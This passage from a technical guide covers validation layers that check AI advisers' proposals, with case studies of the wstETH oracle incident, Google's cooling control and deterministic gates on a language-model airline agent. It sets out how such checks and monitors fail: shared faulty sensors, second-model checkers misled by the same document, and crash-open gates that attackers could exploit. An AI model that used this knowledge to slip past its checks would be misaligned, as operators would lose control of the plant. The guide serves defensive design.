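| Pause the agent and realign the two values by hand | Chaos Labs | Done on 10 March |
| Calculate a timestamp that matches the permitted ratio | Chaos Labs | Promised |
| Reject updates that put the cap below the current rate plus expected growth | Chaos Labs | Promised as a check in the agent |
| Pass corrections that need many steps to people | Chaos Labs | Promised; all these updates later became manual |
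| Require LlamaRisk's signature on manual changes | LlamaRisk | Done in April |
| Refund the borrowers | TokenLogic | Proposed on 11 March |

Chaos Labs' departure from Aave soon afterwards superseded the promised changes to the agent. Its departure plan included switching off its automated engines, and LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* confirms that the engines had published no updates since 8 April. Manual changes through the Risk Steward now need signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs. In late April, LlamaRisk proposed new observations for 21 markets, each with a ratio and a timestamp from the same moment. It had also asked for reviews of the worst update that each agent's limits permit, which a later section discusses.

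TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed a refund of about 513 ether from Aave's treasury. Recoveries from firms that had profited reduced the net cost to about 317 ether. One forum participant supported the refund but objected that service providers have little reason to test carefully if the treasury always pays for mistakes.

In the emergency, Chaos Labs had cut the caps on borrowing wstETH to 1 in both markets, a sensible fallback while the price was wrong. But raising them from 1 back to 180,000 through the Risk Steward would have taken 18 doublings, so ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) put the old values to a full vote. The design of a fallback should include a plan for restoring normal settings.

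### A procedure for choosing the response

The order of the following questions matters, because a later response may rely on an earlier test.

1. Is the present value safe until the next decision? If it is not, start the fallback at once and alert a person.
2. Does the proposal contain linked values? If so, treat them as one action, and never correct one without recalculating and testing the rest.
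3. Does the proposal look like an error, for example because it is far beyond the limit or because data are missing? If so, refuse it, keep the present value and alert a person.
4. Is there a nearest permitted value that still serves the purpose of the proposal? If so, project, ideally to a point slightly inside the limit, and test the result like a new proposal.
5. Can the adviser use a reason, and is there time? If so, return the reason and allow a fixed number of further attempts.
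6. Otherwise, keep the present value and pass the proposal to a person, with a deadline after which the fallback starts.

For the proposal of 9.2 °C, the answer to the first question is yes, because 8.4 °C is below the limit of 8.55 °C. The second question does not apply because there is only one value. Suppose the engineers treat anything more than 0.5 °C above a limit as a possible error. The proposal is 0.65 °C above the limit, and an adviser that takes its step bound into account should not propose a step of 0.8 °C. The layer therefore keeps the water at 8.4 °C and alerts the operator. If the room reaches 26.8 °C in the next 15 minutes, the answer to the first question changes to no, and the water goes down to 7.9 °C whether or not the operator has replied.

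## Building a validation layer that does not share the adviser's faults

When the cooling plant's validation layer kept the water at 8.4 °C, it relied on a reading of 26.5 °C from the room. If that reading comes from the adviser's own sensor and the sensor is wrong, the layer makes the same mistake as the adviser.

### A checker that reads the faulty sensor

Suppose the room is at 26.5 °C but the sensor reads 25.5 °C. The room appears fairly cool, so the adviser proposes water at 8.9 °C to save electricity. The validation layer runs different code on a different computer but takes the room temperature from the same sensor.

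| Check on 8.9 °C | With the faulty reading, 25.5 °C | With the true temperature, 26.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Range, 6 to 10 °C | Pass | Pass |
| Step from 8.4 °C, at most 0.5 °C | Pass | Pass |
| Look-ahead limit | 9.3 °C, so pass | 8.55 °C, so refuse |

Once the proposal takes effect, the room can reach 27.05 °C within 15 minutes. The layer keeps checking later proposals, but it can only keep the *reading* at or below 27 °C, so the room itself can reach 28 °C. The log would show nothing unusual, because every proposal passed every check.

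A second sensor, with its own wiring, would read about 26.5 °C. The layer could then use the warmer reading, refuse the proposal, and alert the operator whenever the two sensors differ by more than 0.3 °C. Two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but with three, the layer can use the middle value, which a single faulty sensor cannot push outside the range of the two good readings. Three sensors in the same cold draught will all read low, so it helps to measure something else as well, such as the machines' power use. Nearly all the electricity they draw becomes heat, so if their power use rises while the room seems to cool, the thermometers may be at fault.

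*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a mismatch of this kind in a real building. A sensor in the shared supply pipe checked the water against an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). Each chiller had its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher, so a set point of 45 °F produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43 °F. The adviser learned this offset and chose 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F. The paper presents this as an improvement but does not say which sensor had drifted. It was an improvement if the pipe sensor was accurate, but if the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was 2 °F too warm and a check on the pipe reading could not reveal it.

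When Luo and colleagues examined their buildings' data, they found stuck sensors, sensors whose readings jumped suddenly, and readings in different units from the limits they were supposed to meet. Yet in the *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) by Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, more than 90% of respondents on average were very or mostly confident in their operational data.

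### Six tests of independence

"Independent" is too vague to check, so it helps to divide it into parts that an engineer can test one at a time.

| Part | How to test it | What can go wrong if both share it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | List the libraries and settings files that both programs load | One wrong conversion from °F to °C corrupts both the proposal and the check |
| Process | Stop the adviser, then overload it, and see whether the layer still answers on time | One crash disables both |
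| Data source | Trace every value the layer uses back to a sensor or record | A proposal based on a false reading passes |
| Write permissions | Log in as the adviser and try to change a limit, a reading and the log | The adviser, or an attacker who controls it, loosens a limit first |
| Team | Find out who wrote the rules and what targets they have to meet | Both programs contain the same misunderstanding of the plant |
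| Authority to refuse | Submit an absurd proposal and see whether the refusal stands without anyone's consent | The layer reports a problem while the proposal takes effect |

A layer can pass five of these six tests and still fail because of the remaining one, as the faulty sensor example shows. The adviser and the layer can safely share some things, such as a list of limits that the adviser cannot edit and somebody else has reviewed. Separate teams probably cost the most, so a small plant might settle for one outside engineer who writes the rules from the equipment manuals without looking at the adviser's design.

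A filter inside the adviser usually fails several of these tests. The adviser built by Luo and colleagues used the same neural networks to predict both the energy use and the future sensor readings for each possible action, and discarded actions whose predicted readings broke a limit. In early versions, the predictions often depended only on the current state and not on the action. Such a network predicts the same temperature whether the water is set to 6 or 10 °C, so the filter accepts both settings or rejects both. The building's own management system ran further safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

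### The order of the checks

The plant's layer could apply eight checks. The examples assume that the water is at 8.4 °C and the room at 26.5 °C.

| Check | Question | Example of a proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Is the proposal complete, with the right type and unit? | "47.3", with no unit (8.5 °C in °F) |
| 2. Allowlist | Is the action on the list? | "Stop pump 2" |
| 3. Range | May the parameter ever have this value? | 10.5 °C |
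| 4. Step and waiting time | Is the change small enough, and long enough after the last one? | 9.2 °C |
| 5. State-dependent limit | Is the value safe in the present state? | 8.8 °C |
| 6. Consistency | Do the values fit together? | 8.5 °C with the pumps at half speed, if the adviser also controlled the pumps |
| 7. Simulation | What would happen in a detailed model of the whole plant? | 8.5 °C just before a planned chiller restart |
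| 8. Human approval | Does a person who knows the situation agree? | 8.5 °C an hour before new machines arrive |

The format check has to come first because the other checks can misread a malformed value. For example, a faulty calculation may produce the value "not a number". In most programming languages, any size comparison with this value is false. A range check that rejects values below 6 or above 10 will therefore let "not a number" through, while one that accepts only values that are at least 6 and at most 10 will reject it.

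The remaining checks should mostly run from quickest to slowest. Comparing two numbers takes microseconds, while a simulation may take minutes. People's attention is the scarcest resource, so they should see only proposals that have passed every automatic check.

The order of checks 3 to 6 does not affect the decision, because a proposal must pass all of them, but it can affect which reason the adviser receives. The airline system of Reddy and colleagues stops at the first failed check and returns only that reason, so an agent whose call breaks three rules may need three more attempts. It seems better to run all the quick checks and return every reason together. The log would then show that 9.2 °C broke both the step bound and the look-ahead limit.

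Any change to a proposal, including one made by the approver, sends it back to check 1. The consistency check must also test the combined result of the values, as the wstETH incident showed.

For the simulation, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) recommends testing an adviser's actions in advance on a *digital twin*, a detailed model that engineers keep in step with the real data centre. A twin is expensive to build, and Luo and colleagues lacked an accurate enough simulator for their buildings. A twin trained on the same records as the adviser could repeat the adviser's errors, so one based on physics and equipment measurements is a better check. Passing the simulation should never override an earlier check's refusal.

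### One route to the equipment, and no stale approvals

A check protects the plant only if every command passes through it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this an explicit assumption of its design for software agents, in which the language model submits a proposal and a justification, and a separate component must make every change to the system. In the cooling plant, only the validation layer's account should have permission to write to the valve controller. An engineer can test this by listing every account, cable and program that can reach the controller, which may well include a supplier's remote-support login or an old maintenance script. Operators still need a way to act in an emergency, which can be a separate panel that the adviser's network cannot reach.

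The state can also change between the check and the execution. Suppose the layer passes 8.5 °C with the room at 26.5 °C, and the operator approves it 12 minutes later, when the room is at 26.8 °C and the look-ahead limit has fallen to 8.2 °C. If the controller sets 8.5 °C, the room could reach 27.15 °C. The layer should therefore repeat all the automatic checks immediately before execution, and every approval should expire after a fixed time.

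Two proposals can each pass validation but together exceed a limit if the layer checks both before either takes effect. For example, two agents might each propose a $60 refund on an order with $100 left to refund. The layer has to lock the record while it checks and executes one proposal, so that it checks the other against the new balance. He and Yu's design also logs a snapshot of the data behind each decision, so an investigator can later repeat the decision with the same inputs.

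### When the layer itself fails

The validation layer can crash, run out of time, lose a sensor, or contain limits that contradict one another. Its designers have to choose the response to these failures in advance, and the right choice depends on what happens if nobody acts.

| System | Response when the layer fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that issues refunds | Refuse | A late refund does little harm |
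| A pump that supports a patient's blood pressure | Hold the present rate and sound an alarm | Stopping the drug suddenly could be dangerous |
| The cooling plant | Hold for one interval, then fall back | The room may be warming |

With the room at 26.5 °C, holding the plant's water at 8.4 °C for a second interval could take the room above its maximum temperature, as calculated earlier. The fallback therefore has to begin after the first interval.

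A crashed layer cannot start the fallback, so the valve controller should do it. The controller expects a signal from the layer every 15 minutes. If none arrives, it lowers the water temperature by 0.5 °C per interval until it reaches a safe fixed setting. In the worst case, the room temperature then peaks at 26.85 °C. The signal should show that the checks work, not merely that the computer is on, so the layer could test itself with a proposal of 15 °C and send the signal only if it rejects that proposal.

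Reddy and colleagues let proposals through when a check crashes. This is defensible in a benchmark where a wrongly cancelled booking affects nobody, but in a deployed system, attackers could bypass the check with any input that crashes it.

### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Google's data centres are the best-known industrial case of a learned adviser whose recommendations pass through several separate checks. Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At that stage, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without the manual work. In August 2018, Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly.

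Every five minutes, the cloud system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of many possible actions. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against a list of constraints written by the operators. The chosen action then went to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints.

| Safety mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
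| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions whose effects the model cannot predict with confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects breaches of the safety constraints |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | Presumably reveals a lost connection quickly |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Ends AI control after a breach |
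| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes when control passes back |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Runs the cooling when the AI does not |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI at any time |

The local check ran in a different place from the adviser, used its own constraints and had the authority to refuse. Gamble and Gao do not mention separate sensors for it, so a faulty reading might have misled both checks. Google also deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency rose from about 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later.

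### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane adapted this method for a university's chiller plant and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their adviser controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps in use, and had to stay within two sets of limits.

There were 59 limits on the actions themselves. The adviser generated up to 100,000 possible actions every five minutes, all of which already met these limits, so it could guarantee that it would never propose a breach. Another 24 limits applied to future sensor readings, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the adviser discarded an action unless

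*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the spread among the ten networks, *u* is the upper limit, and *α* was set to 1. If the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.5 °F, an action passes with a spread of 0.3 °F but not with a spread of 0.7 °F. The spread makes the filter cautious where the networks disagree. But all ten learned from the same data, so a faulty sensor could make them agree on a wrong answer.

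The buildings' ordinary rule-based controller remained in place. The adviser could take over only after an operator turned a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if the adviser broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff could also end AI control whenever a recommendation worried them.

Each trial lasted three months, and at least one took place in 2021. The adviser and the rules were in control on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, which gave the savings of 9% and 13% mentioned earlier. For one trial, they also report that the two controllers met the limits on sensor readings at comparable rates.

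The limits were hard to write. The facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but had never needed to list every constraint in advance. Some combinations of limits left the adviser with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. The researchers found several of these problems by comparing the adviser's choices with those of the rules, which is an easy way to look for wrongly set limits in any plant that already has a working controller.

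### Switching to a simple controller

The return to rules in both systems resembles *Simplex*, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *Runtime assurance* is a broader name for such designs, used especially in aviation.

The main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch. They don't have to prove anything about the neural network, because the monitor transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

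In the cooling plant, the simple controller lowers the water temperature by 0.5 °C per interval until it reaches 7.8 °C, then holds it there. The calculation behind the look-ahead limit shows whether this would still work after the adviser's next action, so it can also serve as the monitor. After an ordinary refusal, the adviser makes the next proposal as usual, but after a Simplex switch, the simple controller stays in charge until the plant meets a condition for returning control to the adviser.

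That condition needs some margin. If the adviser regains control as soon as its proposals are safe again, it may push the room straight back to the limit, and the two controllers will keep alternating. The plant could require the room to stay below 26 °C for an hour first. It could also require a person to restore AI control, as Trane's staff had to do after a manual shutdown. Requiring a person reduces the energy savings somewhat, but ensures that somebody looks for the cause before the adviser resumes.

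Industrial safety standards take separation further. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes the system that runs a process from the system that brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Unless engineers also build the control system to the safety standard, they must keep the two separate enough that a control fault cannot undermine the safety function. In the cooling plant, a cut-out that stops the chiller before its water freezes should have its own temperature sensor and relay, and no connection to the adviser's network. The validation layer does not replace the cut-out, because the layer changes whenever the adviser's task changes and the cut-out should stay the same for years.

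### Learned cooling control in 2026

Both cooling cases describe past deployments. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that its data centres used only 9% more energy in 2025 than their computing equipment alone, but does not mention AI control of cooling, so it is unclear how much of the 2018 system still runs. The type of model is also disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. A check on the output works the same way for either type of model.

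Some commercial products set cooling values automatically, including those of Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics (Uptime Institute, 2025). Phaidra (2026) announced that its learned agent was sending set points to liquid-cooling units in live data centres of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. It said the two companies were extending the agent across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra says the agent responds to a change in load in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for a conventional controller, and reduces temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. These are the vendor's own claims, but if the response time is right, nobody could approve each proposal in time, and all the checking would have to be automatic.

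Reported savings are hard to compare. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. It also cites criticism that Google's 40% figure was not peer reviewed and could not be reproduced. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites.

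In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 31% of operators said they would let a well-trained AI control settings such as cooling set points within predefined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

### Deterministic checks for a language-model agent

Reddy and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence on which checks help with language-model advisers. They tested an airline's customer-service agent on 50 simulated tasks, running each task five times. The booking tools accepted any well-formed command, even one the airline's policy forbade. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, without outside checks, 78% of its failures left a wrong record and no error message.

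The researchers added four small programs, called gates, to inspect each command before it changed a record. The success rate rose by about 12 points, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks completed correctly in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a command, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

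They then audited the four gates and a fifth they had left out of the main test. A block counted as correct if the reference solution avoided the blocked command.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removing it on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage charges must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
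| Basic-economy rule (left out of the main test) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

One gate provided almost all the benefit, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. The passenger gate is harder to judge because all its blocks were correct, yet the agent succeeded more often without it. The agent may not have recovered after a refusal, or the difference may be due to chance, since the researchers give no margins of error for these effects. An airline might still want to keep that gate, because preventing a forbidden change can matter more than completing the task.

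In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while each setup without gates did so at most once in 16. The gate checked the booking record rather than the customer's claims. It would not have helped if the record had been wrong, because the gates and the agent use the same database.

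The gates did not help everywhere. In another airline task, the agent kept hitting the same refusal and failed all five runs. In a retail test, where the tools already enforced their own rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be due to chance, but a faulty gate also blocked corrected commands that the tool would have accepted. In a general test of tool use, the gate blocked nothing in 200 cases. With the airline gates, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, did worse than before on three tasks in which gates blocked something, although its overall success rate rose.

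Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy that the tasks test and did not try them on new tasks. They also did not test whether emphasising the same rules in the prompt would have produced part of the gain. On eight tasks chosen because they contained many violations, the gain was 30 points instead of about 12, so a buyer should ask how a supplier selected the cases in a demonstration.

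### A second model as the checker

A deterministic gate needs a rule that a program can check against the data, such as "No refund after 24 hours". A second language model can also apply vaguer rules, at least roughly, such as "treat bereaved customers with discretion", and can flag problems that no written rule covers.

A second model used to check the adviser often fails on the same cases. Suppose the adviser makes 20 errors in 1,000 proposals, and the checker misses 10% of errors in tests. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the adviser's errors, about 2 errors get through. But if 8 of the 20 come from a document that misleads both models, the checker misses all 8 and about 1 of the other 12, so about 9 get through. Using a different supplier's model may reduce this overlap but cannot eliminate it while both models read the same document.

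He and Yu check each proposal in two ways. A policy check tests it against the organisation's policies and the true state of the system. A consistency check tests whether it fits the model's own justification and the partial view of the system that the model received. In their own tests of a prototype for managing cloud computers, on their own benchmark, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency check rejected the remaining 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The consistency check is less independent of the model, because a model that has misunderstood the situation can still give a justification that fits its proposal perfectly.

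It makes sense to let rules decide whatever they can and use a second model only for the rest. The second model should be able to refuse a proposal or refer it to a person, but never to overturn a rule's refusal. It should also receive the original records instead of the adviser's summary, because a persuasive summary could mislead it.

### Human approval as one check among several

A person may know things that no database records, such as that new machines will arrive in an hour. But people are poor at routine checking. The cooling plant's adviser makes 96 proposals a day. If one in 1,000 is harmful and passes every automatic check, an operator who has to approve each proposal will see a harmful one about every ten days, after roughly a thousand good ones. At Google's interval of five minutes, one site would produce 288 proposals a day.

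Approval records, like override logs on infusion pumps, do not show how many wrong proposals people catch, and the person approving may not have read to the end, like the Citigroup trader. Reviewers are also limited by the information they can see. A person who saw only the database commands in the 38 pairs described earlier could not tell the two cases in each pair apart any better than the language model could, because they look identical before execution.

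An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding a known bad proposal to the queue, with a block that stops it from taking effect if approved. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, review removes about 60% of such errors, and the other checks have to be strong enough to make the remaining 40% an acceptable risk.

A reviewer's independence also depends on how the screen presents a proposal. A reviewer who sees "8.5 °C, recommended" and a green tick is checking the adviser with the adviser's own information. The plant's screen could instead show the second sensor's reading and the coming day's schedule, and have the operator enter a suitable temperature before the proposed one appears. That takes perhaps a minute per proposal, which is too long for 96 proposals a day but reasonable for two or three.

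Human approval is best reserved for proposals that are hard to undo, unlike anything the plant has done before, or dependent on facts the sensors cannot measure. If nobody answers before the deadline, the layer must reject the proposal, because otherwise an unread message would count as approval.

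## Testing the limits and auditing their operation

The cooling plant's validation layer now has up to eight checks, a fallback and a deadline for the operator. Before it controls real valves, its engineers should test it in stages, starting with the cheapest tests, so that they can fix faults at a desk in minutes rather than discover them in the running plant, where they could destroy machines.

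### Tests before release

Boundary tests come first because many faults occur exactly at a limit, where programmers easily confuse "less than" with "at most". For each limit, the tester tries the limit itself and one setting on either side. For the range of 6 to 10 °C, the layer should refuse 5.9 and 10.1 °C and accept 6.0, 6.1, 9.9 and 10.0 °C. In each test, the present setting should be close enough to the proposed one that the step bound does not affect the result.

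Computer arithmetic causes another, less obvious fault. Most programs store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 7.8 or 8.3 exactly. They calculate the difference as 0.5000000000000009, so a layer that limits steps to 0.5 °C refuses a legitimate change from 8.3 to 7.8 °C. When the room is at 27 °C and the water is at 8.3 °C, 7.8 °C is the only setting that keeps the room safe. No other pair of settings half a degree apart triggers this refusal, so a tester who tries only 8.4 and 8.9 °C will miss it. Storing temperatures as whole tenths of a degree removes the fault, since 83 − 78 is exactly 5.

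The next tests combine values. A program can try all 119,351 combinations of 71 room temperatures, 41 present settings and 41 proposals in seconds. The tester can check the answers against rules that every right answer obeys, since a copy of the layer's own formula would also copy its errors. For example, a warmer room must never raise the upper limit on the water setting, and the room must stay at or below 27 °C in a separate simulation of each accepted proposal.

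Five more parameters with ten values each would bring the total to almost 12 billion combinations. A generator can then draw cases at random, add extra cases near the limits, and include every pair of values at least once. It should vary linked values together, because in the wstETH liquidations each of the two new values passed its own check.

*Proof* covers cases that no generator reaches. A rule-based checker is often short enough for a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Two properties matter most for the plant:

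- In every state of the safe set, the checker accepts at least one setting.
- No setting that the checker accepts can lead out of the safe set.

The solver looks for a counterexample to each property. If it finds one, such as the room at 27 °C with water at 8.3 °C, the engineer has a fault to repair. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every temperature, including those between the tenths of a degree used in the generated tests. But the formula has to match how the program actually runs. A solver that treats temperatures as exact numbers, for example, would find nothing wrong with the step from 8.3 to 7.8 °C. The proof also depends on the model of the room being accurate.

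The engineers then replay past decisions through the layer. Suppose operators changed the water temperature by hand 2,000 times last year, and the layer would have refused 40 of those changes. Somebody who knows the plant should read all 40 and decide whether each was a mistake or a sensible action. Replay can test decisions only one at a time. If the layer had refused a change at 14:00, conditions in the room would have been different at 14:15, but the records cover only what followed the actual change.

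In a *shadow trial*, the adviser and the layer run on live data, but their output goes only to the log while the operators carry on as before. This exposes faults that don't appear in tidy historical data, such as readings that arrive late. The trial should include the hardest conditions, which for a cooling plant means at least one hot week. But the operators keep the room in states they are comfortable with, so the adviser may never encounter the states its own decisions would produce.

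The last test follows one proposal through the whole chain. Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never ran a test like this. At the plant, an engineer warms the room sensor, waits for the adviser to respond and reads the valve's actual position. The engineer then submits a proposal of 15 °C and confirms that the valve does not move, that the log contains the refusal and that the operator has received the alert.

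The chain may include limits set by another organisation. The PRA's notice describes an earlier incident, in May 2018, when Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million order limit, which Citigroup's trading software did not check. Staff split the purchase and entered an order for 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction without a price limit, but they did not notice the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The purchase alone moved the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Sending a trial order of that size to a simulated exchange could have exposed the missing check and shown what happens when the exchange accepts only one of two linked orders.

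### Dosing limits tested against real medication errors

Ordinary records contain few serious mistakes, so replaying them mostly tests whether a validation layer blocks too much. Testers also need realistic errors to find out whether it blocks enough. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers at Helsinki University Hospital built test cases with such errors in 2020 for the infusion pumps in a neonatal intensive care unit.

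The researchers began with the 601 medication errors and near misses that the unit's staff had reported in 2018 and 2019. Only 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of those described how the error had happened. Six were misplaced decimal points, five of which led to ten times the intended rate. Two were mix-ups in which one drug ran at another drug's rate. They turned these two mechanisms into test cases and added rates of twice and five times the intended one to represent smaller errors.

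The upper soft limit for each of four drugs was 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which left room for rounding. Two researchers independently programmed the pumps for two imaginary patients, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg.

| Simulated error | Cases | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None (a usual dose) | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 | 32 |
| Five times | 32 | 26 |
| Twice | 32 | 12 |
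| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The system missed some multiplied doses because each limit was 10% above the highest usual dose, *M*. An error that multiplies the intended dose *d* by *k* causes an alert only when *k* × *d* > 1.1 × *M*, so *d* must be more than 1.1/*k* of *M*. That is 55% for a doubling, 22% for a fivefold error and 11% for a tenfold error. A baby who needs 1 microgram of fentanyl per kilogram per hour could receive 2 without an alert, because the limit is 2.2. All the tenfold errors caused alerts because no dose in the test was below 11% of *M*.

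The mix-ups are harder to catch, because another drug's rate may be too low or may look normal. The study used no lower limits. A lower limit set at 90% of the lowest usual dose, if applied to the published rates, would flag another 18 mix-ups, for a total of 42 out of 98. The other 56 rates lie within the limits for the drug in the pump, so only a comparison with the prescription could detect them. For this reason, the researchers point to pumps that receive their settings directly from the patient's electronic record.

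The study reports no change to the limits as a result of the tests. It recommends examining the alert logs once the limits are in use, which is necessary because all the limits were soft, so an alert did not necessarily prevent an error. Staff reports also omit errors that nobody noticed, so the test cases probably include too few of the errors that are hardest to notice. The method is still easy to copy, and the table listed the errors that the unit's limits would miss, which alert logs could not show.

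### Assuming the worst permitted proposal

Test cases based on past errors cannot cover new kinds of error. In March 2026, after the wstETH liquidations, LlamaRisk recommended in the *Post-Mortem* discussion that an independent reviewer examine each automated agent before Aave approves it. The reviewer would start by assuming that the agent will send the most extreme update its limits permit, then work out the consequences and publish the result. LlamaRisk wanted the same review for agents already in service, and pointed out that a reviewer can do it without seeing the agent's code.

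According to Chaos Labs' reply in the *Post-Mortem* discussion, its tests covered the scenarios that normally occur, which did not include a ratio that nobody had updated for over a year. A review of the worst permitted values might have helped because it does not depend on anyone finding a scenario likely. The reviewer starts from the limits and checks what they would allow, given the worst proposal and the worst starting state.

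For the cooling plant, the reviewer assumes an adviser that always proposes the warmest water it can get accepted. The room starts at 26.5 °C and the water at 8.4 °C, and the model's error is the worst possible.

| Limits in force | Room after one proposal | Room after an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 27.6 °C | 30.9 °C after one hour, and rising |
| Range, step bound and waiting time | 27.05 °C | 30.0 °C after one hour, and rising |
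| The same plus the look-ahead limit | 26.85 °C | 27.0 °C, held there indefinitely |
| All limits, with a single sensor reading 1 °C low | 27.05 °C | Up to 28.0 °C |

The second row shows why the reviewer has to calculate a sequence of steps. One bad step exceeds the maximum by only 0.05 °C, but four take the room to 30 °C. If the operator resets the water 40 minutes after the first wrong change, the room is already at about 28.5 °C. The step bound is based on the assumption that the room can tolerate water 1.5 °C too warm for 40 minutes, but a room that starts at 26.5 °C cannot.

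With the look-ahead limit, the worst sequence of settings the adviser can propose is 8.5, 8.1 and then 7.8 °C indefinitely. The room never exceeds its maximum, but it has no margin for an error larger than the model allows for.

The reviewer should repeat the exercise for every entry on the allowlist and every direction of change:

- An adviser that always asks for colder water reaches 6 °C in five steps and can stay there, wasting electricity until somebody reads the bill.
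- An adviser that alternates between 8.4 and 7.9 °C moves the valves 96 times a day.
- An adviser that refers every decision to the operator sends 96 messages a day, and the operator will soon stop reading them.

None of these breaks a limit. The engineers can accept the drawbacks or add a limit, such as a cap on total valve movement (counting both directions) or a daily maximum for referrals.

When the adviser has several controls, a program should search over whole sequences of actions, because the worst sequence may not begin with the worst first step. With only one control, the worst sequence is easy to guess. The search gives an upper limit on the harm the adviser can do through permitted actions, whatever it has learned, but this limit is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

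### What a run without violations shows

Suppose the plant passes 3,000 tests without a violation. If each test has the same probability *p* of a violation and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 tests produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1% under conditions like those in the tests.

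That assurance may be weaker than it sounds. The plant's adviser makes about 35,000 proposals a year, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 35 violations a year. To bring the upper bound down to one a year, the engineers would need about 105,000 clean tests, which is as many proposals as the adviser makes in three years. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have to restart the count because the repaired adviser is a new version.

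The assumption that tests are independent is often the weakest. A live trial takes 31 days to produce 3,000 proposals, and the room usually changes little in the 15 minutes between them. If each day amounts to one independent test, the trial shows only that fewer than about 9% of days contain a violation. A trial in April also provides little evidence about August. Deliberately adding difficult cases is a good way to find faults, but the pass rate then no longer estimates the rate in service.

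All 32 tenfold errors in the Helsinki results caused alerts, but so few passes show little. Even if those cases had been a random sample, the limits could still miss up to 9% of all such errors.

The tester also has to define a violation by the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. A working layer never executes a setting above 10 °C, so counting such settings shows whether the software works, but not whether 10 °C is the right limit. For the plant, a violation should mean a room above 27 °C, as measured by a sensor that the layer does not use.

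Auditors make a similar distinction between how well a control works and how well it is designed. In June 2018, according to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors reported on 19 controls in Delta One, the business where the mistaken order of 2022 originated. They judged all 19 to be operating effectively but four to be not effectively designed, and gave the controls an overall rating of 79%.

### The audit record

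Tests before release cannot anticipate everything, so the layer should leave a record of each decision that an outsider can check. The plant's record of the proposal of 9.2 °C might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and serial number | 14:00, number 48,213 |
| Inputs | Room sensors 26.5 and 26.4 °C; water 8.4 °C; last change at 13:30 |
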